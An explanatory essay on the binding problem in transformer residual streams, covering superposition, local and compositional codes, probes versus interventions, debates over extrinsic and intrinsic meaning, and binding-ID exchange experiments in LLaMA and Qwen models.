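# The binding problem for features in transformer residual streams

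## How a vector can hold features without saying which belong together

The binding problem is the question of how a system that registers properties separately keeps track of which ones belong to the same thing. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, so a list of colours and shapes can't distinguish the two. Psychologists studied this problem in human vision long before anyone studied it in language models. It also arises in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, because a transformer packs many properties into a single list of numbers.

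### The residual stream and its features

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. The vector is a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. It starts as an embedding, a learned list that depends only on the token, and then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

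The layers alternate between two kinds. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector separately. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads assigns a weight to every token up to the current one, extracts part of the content of their vectors, and adds the extracts to the current token's vector in proportion to the weights. Because of this copying, the vector at a token describes much more than that token. In "a red square and a blue circle", the vector at the last word can carry colours and shapes from the whole phrase, which is why binding becomes a problem.

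A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of possible vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation (the vector at some point in a run) as a weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of a feature and each x is the strength of that feature on the present input. The assumption that real activations have roughly this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. A survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists exceptions, including quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, along with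 every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

Researchers mostly test whether a property is present by using probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the property is decodable, but not that the network's own computation depends on it. To test for that dependence, researchers use an intervention. They change the activation during a run, for instance by removing a direction or pasting in an activation from another run, and look for a change in the output. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Claims supported only by probes belong near the bottom, while a demonstrated effect of an intervention is at the fifth level, just below a full account of the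 mechanism.

### Two scenes, one vector

If red, blue, square and circle each have their own axis, in that order, then a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). The residual stream is additive, so a vector that holds both is their sum, (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1).

Nothing has gone wrong with the features themselves. All four are present at full strength, and four probes would read them without error. What has disappeared is the pairing, and no decoder, however clever, can get it back from this vector, because two different scenes have produced the same numbers. Moving the axes does not help either. Whatever four directions one picks,

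(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle),

since addition ignores the brackets. With one object in view there is no ambiguity. With n objects that all differ in colour and in shape, there are n! ways to pair the colours with the shapes, and all of them give the same sum: 2 scenes for two objects, 6 for three, 120 for five.

Recording location does not show which features belong together if position is only one more property on the list, because position then needs binding as much as colour does. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first artificial neural networks, used an example of this in the early 1960s. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012) gives an extended version with six neurons, one each for triangle, square, yellow, blue, upper position and lower position. A yellow triangle at the top switches on three of them, and adding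 a blue square at the bottom switches on the other three. All six would also be on for a blue triangle at the top and a yellow square at the bottom, and for two other arrangements.

### Superposition is a different difficulty

Superposition is a second way for a vector to lose information about features, and it has received far more attention in the study of transformers. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others.

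The smallest two-dimensional example has three features, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then apply a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is the first vector and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact. If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, their dot products are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. After the ReLU, the correct two features remain, but at half their strength.

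| True strengths | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the third row, the second feature vanishes from the readings when it is less than half as strong as the first. When all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, giving the same point as when none is active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

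Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in toy models that networks learn such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features, two dimensions and features that were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse (seldom active), the network kept more of them at overlapping angles, since features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

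Later theoretical work examines how wide a layer must be for different decoding methods to recover its features. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of k, while methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activation need only a width proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors. The decoder matters even with two features. If two sparse features lie on one line and point in opposite directions, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder explains at most half of the variance of either. A feature can therefore be present even when a linear probe for it scores poorly.

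Researchers are again disputing how much superposition trained transformers contain, though mostly in neurons, the individual units inside MLP layers. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that single neurons represent unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Compression is harder to avoid in the residual stream, because one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all the layers share the one stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but none in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference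 weights in a tiny language model*, also assume that features pass through a stream too narrow to keep them separate.

The binding problem remains however that dispute is resolved. Superposition blurs which features are present and how strongly, whereas binding concerns which features belong together. The red-square example loses the pairing even though its four axes are at right angles and there is no interference. A wider vector reduces interference but does not record which features go together. Shi and colleagues define success as recovering a list of feature strengths. That list is (1, 1, 1, 1) for both scenes above, so even perfect recovery doesn't show which features belong together.

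### One direction per combination

A sum of feature vectors preserves the pairing of colours with shapes if each combination is its own feature. With four axes for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, a scene containing a red square and a blue circle becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and one containing a red circle and a blue square becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). If the features are individual colours and shapes, both scenes produce the same sum and the pairing is lost. *Toy Models of Superposition* similarly notes that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

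With two colours and two shapes, this remedy needs no extra directions, because both schemes use four. Eight colours and eight shapes take 16 directions if each property has its own, and 64 if each combination does. Adding eight sizes raises these figures to 24 and 512.

The contrast between the two schemes, as interpretability researchers now use it, comes from an informal Anthropic note, *Distributed Representations*. In it, Olah (2023) borrows from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe several ways that neurons might encode coloured shapes. A "local" code has one neuron for each colour-shape pair. It looks wasteful, but it can represent any set of objects, such as a red circle together with a blue square. A "compositional" code has separate neurons for colours and for shapes and represents an object by their joint activity. It needs fewer neurons, but it loses the ability to represent two objects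 at once, among other things.

Suppose a unit in the next layer should respond to black circles and white triangles, and stay silent for black triangles and white circles. Positive weights on the two wanted neurons achieve this with the local code, but no choice of weights works with the compositional code. The input from a black circle plus the input from a white triangle is the sum of four weights (black, circle, white, triangle), and a black triangle plus a white circle gives the same sum. The first two inputs therefore cannot both lie above a threshold while the other two both lie below it. This is the same identity as in the red-square example, but here it causes a problem even with a single object. Further nonlinear processing can work out the combination when only one object is present, but not when two objects have already been added together.

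Olah's third case is a dense code, which represents all the coloured shapes with only four neurons, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. This is maximal superposition. Its features are again whole combinations, and it keeps colour and shape together for a single object despite the extreme overlap. Overlap and loss of binding can therefore occur separately, since the red-square example loses binding without any overlap.

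Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A vector of m bits has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in every possible combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so the vector can represent only m features. If the features never occur together, it can represent 2ᵐ. Most real cases lie in between because only a few features are active at a time, and a network can use the states left over from unused combinations to store other things.

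Giving each of 64 combinations its own direction does not require 64 dimensions, provided that few of the combinations occur at once. For a fixed tolerance of overlap, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width of the residual stream. This weakens the objection that a direction for every combination would take too many dimensions. Neuroscientists have had the same argument about whether the brain could have a cell for every combination. Velik reports the standard objection that this leads to a combinatorial explosion, but also describes a calculation by Ghose and Maunsell, who estimated how many neurons the visual cortex would need for all distinguishable percepts and concluded that the explosion is not really a problem.

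The more serious cost, to my reading of neither camp's arithmetic but of the scheme itself, lies in learning.

If "red square" and "red circle" have unrelated directions, what a network learns about red squares does not carry over to red circles, and a purple triangle that never occurred in training has no direction. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) raise this objection in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, arguing that features specific to each object lack a common format, which makes the objects hard to compare.

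A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code, because it only has to add up the neurons for red squares, red circles and so on. But Olah thinks it is wrong to say such a code has a red feature. The network itself may never add up those neurons, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses a red feature.

### From human vision to artificial networks

In psychology the problem is tied above all to Anne Treisman. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers colours, orientations and other simple features early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once, and that it joins them into objects only where a person directs attention, one location after another. Attention in this sense is the "glue" between features. (It shares little more than a name with the attention layers of a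 transformer.)

Their first experiment timed six people as they searched for a target letter in displays of 1 to 30 letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so that only its combination of color and shape distinguished it, search time rose linearly with the number of letters. It rose a little under half as steeply when the target was present as when it was absent, as expected if people check letters one at a time and stop when they find the target. Treisman and Gelade estimated that this scan took about 60 milliseconds per letter. When the target was either a blue letter or an S, so that a single feature was enough to identify it, each additional letter added an average of only 3.1 milliseconds on displays that contained a target. The pattern fits a process that checks all the letters at once for a single feature but checks them one at a time for a combination.

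The theory also predicts that, without attention, features are not tied to objects and should sometimes recombine wrongly, into what Treisman called illusory conjunctions. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019), in *The eye that binds*, describe the five experiments in which Treisman and Schmidt looked for these errors. Participants had to report two digits at the sides of a display and, as a secondary task, the features of the items in between. In a substantial share of their errors, they gave an object a feature that belonged to another object in the display.

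Psychologists still disagree about how general the problem is. Scholte and de Haan argued in 2025 that vision needs no separate integration step, partly because visual neurons tend to respond to several features jointly. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with cases of systematic misbinding. In one, moving dots at the edge of a display have the opposite pairing of colour and direction from those at the centre, and people who look at the centre can see the central pairing at the edge too. This misbinding is hard to explain if the visual system never has to combine colour and motion.

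Greff and colleagues extended the problem to artificial networks in general. They illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, and call the collision by an older name, the "superposition catastrophe", which the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg introduced in 1986. The name can be confusing because "superposition" here means adding whole objects together, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), not having more features than dimensions.

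"On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks" divides the problem into three tasks: separating the input into objects, keeping the objects' features apart inside the network, and using the objects in reasoning. It attributes the poor generalisation of neural networks, as they were in 2020, to failure at these tasks. The second task is the relevant one for a residual stream. It requires that whatever separates the objects vary independently of their features, because otherwise the network could not represent a combination of features it had never encountered.

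In the shapes example, the vector can record the pairing if the square's features have strength 1 and the circle's features have strength 0.5. The first scene is then (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and the second is (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5), and features of equal strength belong together. But strength can then no longer express how vivid a colour is, so a marker used only for grouping would be better. Greff and colleagues review several candidates, including extra grouping information attached to each feature, products of a vector for a role and a vector for what fills it, and separate slots for separate objects. They count self-attention models, the family that includes transformers, among the networks with slots.

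## The view that feature labels belong to the observer

If a square's features have strength 1 and a circle's have strength 0.5, anyone who knows the convention can tell from the vector which features belong to which shape, but the network may not use the difference in strength. An extrinsic interpretation of an activation relates it to categories that an outside observer supplies, such as "red" or "belongs to the square", while an intrinsic interpretation describes what the activation does for the rest of the network. Defenders of the extrinsic view hold that the usual evidence about features supports only extrinsic interpretations, because the labels came from the observer.

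### What a probe measures

To train a probe for colour–shape pairings, a researcher first labels a set of scenes with their pairings, and the network plays no part in choosing the labels. The probe would train just as well if the researcher had called the two kinds of scene "A" and "B". *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that a probe's score depends on the probe's design and dataset as well as on the model.

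The survey also describes probe training as a way to estimate mutual information, which makes the extrinsic view easy to state exactly. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, give the definition for a brain with states X and external stimuli S:

I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X).

H(S) is the observer's uncertainty about the stimulus, in bits, before looking at the brain, and H(S|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the stimulus is one of two equally likely scenes, a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle, so H(S) is 1 bit. If the vector is the plain sum (1, 1, 1, 1) in both cases, the observer learns nothing about the pairing and I is 0. If the vector gives the square's features larger values, no uncertainty remains and I is 1 bit. Oizumi and colleagues call this quantity extrinsic information.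 The formula doesn't depend on what happens after X, so its value would be the same if every later layer ignored the difference.

They contrast it with the intrinsic information of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed. Intrinsic information depends only on the system's own states and on the probabilities with which one state leads to another. In the 2.0 version of the theory, the measure for a present state x is its effective information:

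ei(x) = D( p(past | x) ‖ p(past) ).

Here p(past | x) is the probability of each past state, given that the system is now in state x, and p(past) treats every past state as equally likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. If the past state has no effect on the present one, the two distributions are the same and ei is zero.

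Two imaginary networks show how the measures come apart. Both mark the pairing by strength in an early layer. In one, a later layer responds to the difference in strength; in the other, the later layer only checks which of the four features are present. Treating the early layer as the past and the later one as the present (a simplification, since the theory concerns a system that acts on itself over time), and allowing only the two pairings as past states, we get:

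| What the later layer responds to | Extrinsic information in the early layer about the scene | Effective information in the later layer about the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are stronger | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only which features are present | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A probe on the early layer would score perfectly in both networks.

Oizumi and colleagues add two qualifications that matter for any claim to have identified something "from inside". First, an external observer can still calculate intrinsic information, because "intrinsic" describes what the quantity depends on, not who measures it. Second, the measure involves some choice by the observer. The transition probabilities belong to the system, but the assumption that all past states are equally likely does not, and for continuous quantities, such as a transformer's activations, there isn't even a unique way to make that assumption.

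### The tree's shadow

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, give the fullest argument for the extrinsic view of decoded content. In their running example, Alice sees her house on fire and sends Bob a text message. Shannon's theory of communication measures the information in the message by how improbable its symbols are, and leaves the sender and receiver to provide the meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi think neuroscientists forget this when they speak of neural codes. A researcher may be able to decode "house" from activity in some area of Alice's brain, but the researcher supplies that label. They note that we could also work out the time of day from the length or direction of a tree's shadow, but this would not mean that the shadow encodes time for the tree.

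They also give the example of the cerebellum. A person can lose all of it, they say, with little change in experience, even though it has four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex and researchers can decode sensory, motor, cognitive and emotional variables from its activity. They also describe two units driven by the same input. Each unit carries information about the other, but changing one directly doesn't affect the other. Similarly, a probe in a transformer might read the square's colour from a token's vector only because the vector and the label both depend on the same earlier word.

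Zaeemzadeh and Tononi explain meaning by structure instead of codes. They propose that the meaning of a brain state is the set of causes and effects that the parts of the system specify within that system, together with the overlaps among those causes and effects, which they call relations. These relations bind features by tying the house and the fire to a place and to their colours. Their definition of meaning doesn't depend on an observer, a function or an environment. But they also identify this structure with conscious experience ("the feeling is the meaning"), and they hold that digital computers have the wrong physical architecture to support much of it. On their view, a machine that behaved like Alice might store a decodable description of a burning house that had no meaning for the machine itself.

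The shadow example shows that decoding is not enough for meaning, and one can accept that without any theory of consciousness. The conclusion about computers, however, follows only if meaning is feeling and the theory is right about which physical systems feel. The analogy is also imperfect, because a shadow's length has no effect on the tree, whereas every later layer of a transformer takes the residual stream as input. It fits a pairing of features that no later layer responds to, but is much weaker for one that changes the model's answer.

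Neuroscientists who are not committed to integrated information theory make the more modest point. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) consider a decoder that distinguishes one image of a cat from one image of a dog. It should work on responses from almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, which does not separate cats from dogs as categories. Testing the decoder on images of other cats and dogs supports a stronger claim. The corresponding test for binding would use colour–shape pairs that were not in the probe's training data.

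Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a successful linear decoder shows only that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read the information. Anyone who calls the activity a representation is also claiming that other brain regions do read it and that it affects behaviour, which ideally should be tested with an intervention. They also warn against over-interpreting the decoder's weights. In a brain scan, a location that carries no information about the stimulus can receive a large weight because it helps cancel noise it shares with an informative location. For the same reason, the direction a probe finds may not be the direction that later layers respond to.

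### The reply from causal role

Some philosophers extend the argument from labels to computation itself. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that symbolic computation is a description rather than an intrinsic physical process. The description depends on a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. In one of Lerchner's examples, we could read a single voltage curve as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music reversed and inverted, or as a series of stock prices, and nothing in the voltage favours any of these readings. If this is right, then even the statement "this activation binds red to square" describes our map of the network.

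Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, fully accept that labels belong to the observer but deny that the point extends any further. Calling a high voltage in a transistor "1" is a convention, but once engineers have built the device, convention doesn't determine whether that voltage opens a gate and drives the next transistor. Similarly, they argue, observers may interpret a hidden activation in a neural network differently, but its effect on downstream activations is part of the system's physical organisation.

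They set two conditions for a computational property to belong to the system. First, it must stay the same under any renaming of the variables that leaves the dynamics unchanged, as a triangle's angles stay the same when the x- and y-axes are swapped. Second, it must depend on an organisation of variables that constrain one another, and show up in how the system would respond to interventions. A recording can replay a network's activity perfectly and still fail the second condition, because changing an intermediate state of the recording does not have the effects that the same change would have in the network.

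Their main argument is that an experiment can refute a causal claim but not a choice of label. Swapping the words "red" and "blue" throughout a description of a network doesn't change any prediction about interventions. But suppose a researcher claims that one component of the activation ties a colour to the square. Then swapping that component between two objects should swap the colours in the model's answers. If the answers don't change, the claim is false, whatever words the researcher used.

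This is a good reply to the argument from labels. It makes the question of whether a pairing makes a difference inside the network a factual one, which an outsider can settle by experiment. An observer must still decide where the system ends, which variables to describe and which interventions to allow, and Ma and Kanai don't claim that the network makes these choices. They argue that evidence can count against a bad choice, since the dependencies it predicts may fail to appear. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the broader objection to such accounts that grounding a computation in a mechanism gives it no significance for the system itself, and no standard by which the system could be right or wrong. That objection has force against a theory of meaning, but it doesn't affect the result of the exchange experiment.

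### Whether a causal role fixes one label

A causal role narrows the possible interpretations of an activation, but how far depends on what one allows as a translation between the network and its description. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement precisely. Let L be the network, H a simpler algorithm, τ a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and ω a map from interventions on L to interventions on H. The algorithm describes the network if, for every intervention i that the map covers,

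τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. This is stricter than fitting a label to recorded activity, because the match must also hold for what would happen under interventions.

What a circuit represents can depend on which interventions we allow. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a circuit takes four bits and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two results agree. A second circuit stores the first result and the final answer, but has no component for whether the last two bits match. A reversible recoding turns it into the original circuit, since comparing the first result with the final answer recovers the missing one. The second circuit therefore represents "the last two bits match" if we allow interventions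 that coordinate two components, but not if we can only intervene on each component separately. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules about such mappings may allow too many claims about representation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the same task if there is no limit on the complexity of the translation between them. The match holds even under interventions that copy part of an activation from one input's run into another's. They then trained flexible nonlinear translations on language models with random weights, using a task in which the model must name the person who receives something in a sentence. The translations predicted the effects of the interventions with 100% accuracy, although the untrained models could not do the task.

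The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, a near-perfect match appeared only in the fully trained model, so the restriction made the test informative again. But the restriction needs a justification. For brains, Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest preferring decoders that single neurons could implement. The counterpart for a transformer would be to allow only readings of the residual stream that the next layer could compute. This bases the choice on what the network can compute, though the details are still open to dispute.

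A more ambitious hope is that the relations among a network's parts might determine the labels without outside help. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested a version of this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig measured how similar the incoming weights were for each pair of output neurons, shuffled the neurons, and tried to recover which neuron stood for which digit from the table of similarities alone. The method compared all 3,628,800 possible orderings of each shuffled table with an average table from five other networks.

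The method identified every digit correctly for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. For networks with standard training, it got 38% right, compared with 10% by chance, even though both kinds of network classified digits about equally well. With only two output neurons, it did no better than chance, because the similarity between two things is the same in either direction.

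So relations can carry far more of the content than the comparison with a shadow suggests, and how much they carry varies with training. But Lässig knew the order of the neurons in the five reference networks and that the candidates were the ten digits. The relations matched each neuron to its counterpart in a labelled network, where a person had supplied names such as "three".

Claims about binding may be easier to defend than claims about labels. Labelling a feature "red" requires a reason to prefer that word to every other word that fits the feature's causal role. To show that the feature is bound to one shape rather than another, one only needs to show that the network treats the two together, and renaming the colours doesn't change whether it does. A claim about binding still presupposes some way to divide the activation into features.

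### Unity in experience

The word "binding" often covers two separate questions. One is whether the system treats features as belonging together. This is a functional question, and an experimenter can answer it by changing the pairing inside the network and checking whether the answer to "What colour is the square?" changes to match. The other is whether the features come together in anyone's experience.

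Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give a reason to think that experience requires more than matching features to objects. Seeing a house on fire is a single experience that contains both the house and the fire. Separate parts could pass signals to one another and match every feature to its object without forming a single subject for whom the features appear together. On their theory, such a subject exists only where the causal powers of the whole cannot be reduced to those of its parts. A transformer on an ordinary computer could then answer every question about red squares correctly without experiencing any of them. One reply is that this argument presupposes which level of description consciousness belongs to. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that a simulated tikka masala is not a real one, but a simulated calculator is a real calculator. Functional binding in a computer is not enough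 if consciousness depends on biochemistry, but if it depends on how a system processes information, the right functional organisation could be all the unity there is. Ma and Kanai leave this question open, but doubt that a standard transformer qualifies, because its activations are transient and do not sustain one another from one session to the next.

Both sides can therefore agree about functional binding in a transformer while they disagree about its experience.

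### Decodable, used and reportable

A claim that a network has bound red to square can rest on three separate findings. The pairing is decodable if a probe can recover it from activations on new examples. It is used if the network's computation depends on it, so that changing the stored pairing changes the output to match the new pairing. It is reportable if the network can output a description of it.

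Neither side accepts that being able to decode a feature shows that the network itself identifies it. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's shadow is decodable too, and Ma and Kanai would ask for an intervention before crediting the network with anything.

Functionalists and defenders of integrated information theory disagree about whether a system's use of information is enough to make that information meaningful for the system. Functionalists say it is, with the qualification that experiments identify the causal role and people supply the words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises the criteria for representation that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, one of which is that the system uses the information to perform its task. This criterion is relative to the task, so a network might use a pairing to answer a question about the square and ignore it when counting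 the objects. Defenders of integrated information theory consider causal effects necessary but not sufficient. They hold that the effects must belong to an integrated whole, and they deny that a digital computer provides one of any significance. They can accept the experiment's result and still deny that it shows the information is meaningful for the system.

When a model answers "red", it produces the label itself, but it may have taken the word from the prompt instead of drawing on the activation that the researcher had in mind, and it learned the word from human text. Ma and Kanai treat verbal reports as insufficient unless they connect to the relevant internal organisation. For a functionalist, a report identifies a binding from inside only if changing the stored pairing changes the report to match. One place to look for such a link is the J-space, a part of the residual stream made of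 directions tied to words the model is disposed to say. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi would not accept even that link as sufficient, because on their theory a computer could talk about its bindings as fluently as Alice talks about the fire without the words meaning anything to it.

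## The view that later layers match features by shared markers

Exchange experiments, which alter a stored pairing and check whether the model's answers change to match, provide the best evidence that a binding can be identified from inside a language model. They support the view that a model attaches a marker to each thing mentioned in the text and a matching marker to that thing's attributes. On this view, attention heads in later layers find the right attribute by comparing markers, so the network has its own procedure for matching things with their attributes, and an observer only has to discover it.

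### Exchanging the markers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed this mechanism and called the marker a binding ID. In their main task, a passage states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name the city where Bob lives. The model can't recall the pairing from its training, because the passage made it up. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

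1. For the k-th pair of entity and attribute, the model forms a binding ID k that doesn't depend on which entity and attribute they are.
2. The vector at the entity's token encodes the entity and k.
3. The vector at the attribute's token encodes the attribute and k.
4. To answer a question about the entity, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same k.

In the simplest version, the model just adds the marker to the content:

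Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

Here f_E(e) represents the entity, f_A(a) represents the attribute, and the b vectors are the markers. The markers b_E(k) and b_A(k) share an index but may be different vectors, so later layers have to treat them as a match.

The mechanism makes two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt tested on LLaMA-30B. The first is factorizability, meaning that each token's vector carries its own content and marker and nothing else that affects the answer. If we replace the vector for France with the vector for the first country in another passage, say Italy, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob where he was. The model's answers followed this pattern. The second prediction is position independence. LLaMA models apply position information inside each attention layer, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position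 in the text without altering the vector. Moving the two people past each other left the answers almost unchanged. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured the later country regardless of whom the question was about.

A stricter test changes only the marker. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first attribute's vector from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancel out. This gave them an estimate of the difference between the two markers, Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0). They then added Δ_A(1) to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the people. The table gives the accuracy measured against the original passage.

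| Markers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With two countries to choose from, an accuracy of zero means the model consistently gives the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. The last row is the most informative because it shows that the model answers correctly as long as the person's marker matches the country's marker, regardless of which marker each person has.

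The markers also work outside the task that produced them. Feng and Steinhardt transplanted markers from sentences about coloured shapes into the capitals task. With three pairs, these markers gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for markers from the capitals task, 0.31 for random directions and 0.33 for guessing. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and its effect grew with model size. In LLaMA-65B, exchanging markers also redirected a longer chain of reasoning, from a person to a country, then to its capital, then to a colour that the question associated with that capital. The exchange reduced accuracy from 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people to between 0.24 and 0.28.

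Adding markers would not solve the problem within a single vector. If all four features of the red square and the blue circle were summed at one token, with b₀ on the square's features and b₁ on the circle's, then

(red + b₀) + (square + b₀) + (blue + b₁) + (circle + b₁) = (blue + b₀) + (square + b₀) + (red + b₁) + (circle + b₁),

and the pairing would disappear just as it did without markers. Binding IDs work because the entity and the attribute sit at different tokens, where each marker stays next to its own content.

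### Markers as order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt did not establish what distinguishes one marker from another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that markers differ mostly by order of mention. They gave Llama2-7B passages describing seven objects in seven lettered boxes, collected the vectors for the box letter in the question, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the vectors were arranged along one direction in the order the passage introduced the boxes.

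Moving a vector along this direction changes the answer in steps. In one passage, the coffee is in Box Z, and the stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat are in later boxes. After one step, the model's answer for Box Z was the stone, and after two steps it was the map. The third step gave the map again, and the fourth gave the string, skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute the repeat and the skip to the continuous scale, on which each rank occupies a range of values, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or jump over the next.

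Order of mention differs from token position. When Dai and colleagues put filler words before the passage, every later token moved but the boxes kept their order, and the values along the direction hardly correlated with the amount of filler. This distinction also explains how a marker can record order and still pass Feng and Steinhardt's test of position independence, which moved the vectors after the model had written the markers into them.

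With one object per box, the order of mention and the pairing always agree, so it is hard to tell which of them a marker represents. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) separates the two with passages such as one in which Alice loves Bob and Carol loves David. Exchanging Bob and David changes the pairing but not the order of the facts, while stating the facts in reverse changes the order but not the pairing. The paper describes the vector at the end of a question as a context offset plus a fact address. Each place in the order has its own address, which is the same in every context. In Qwen2.5-7B, the step from the first address to the second points the same way in different contexts, and it reverses when the passage gives the same facts in reverse order. So the address identifies a fact by its place in the text, and the pairing depends on what the model has stored at that place.

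### How attention can match markers

Markers help only if later components can use them, and attention heads can do so by comparing them across tokens. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current token by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vectors at earlier tokens by another to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax (which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total) turns the scores into weights. If the two matrices keep the markers and discard the content, the scores measure how well the markers match, and the head copies mostly from the tokens that match best.

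Suppose a head scores each of two candidates at 5 times the cosine between its marker and the one in the query. If the two markers are orthogonal, the scores are 5 and 0, and the right candidate gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁰) = 0.993. If the markers have a cosine of 0.8, the scores are 5 and 4, and the weight drops to e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.73, so more than a quarter of what the head copies comes from the wrong candidate. Raising the scale from 5 to 20 brings the weight back up to 0.98 for the same markers. Feng and Steinhardt saw a similar dependence on distance in LLaMA-13B. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they moved two markers close together and recovered when they moved them apart. However, they only speculated that attention heads compare the markers.

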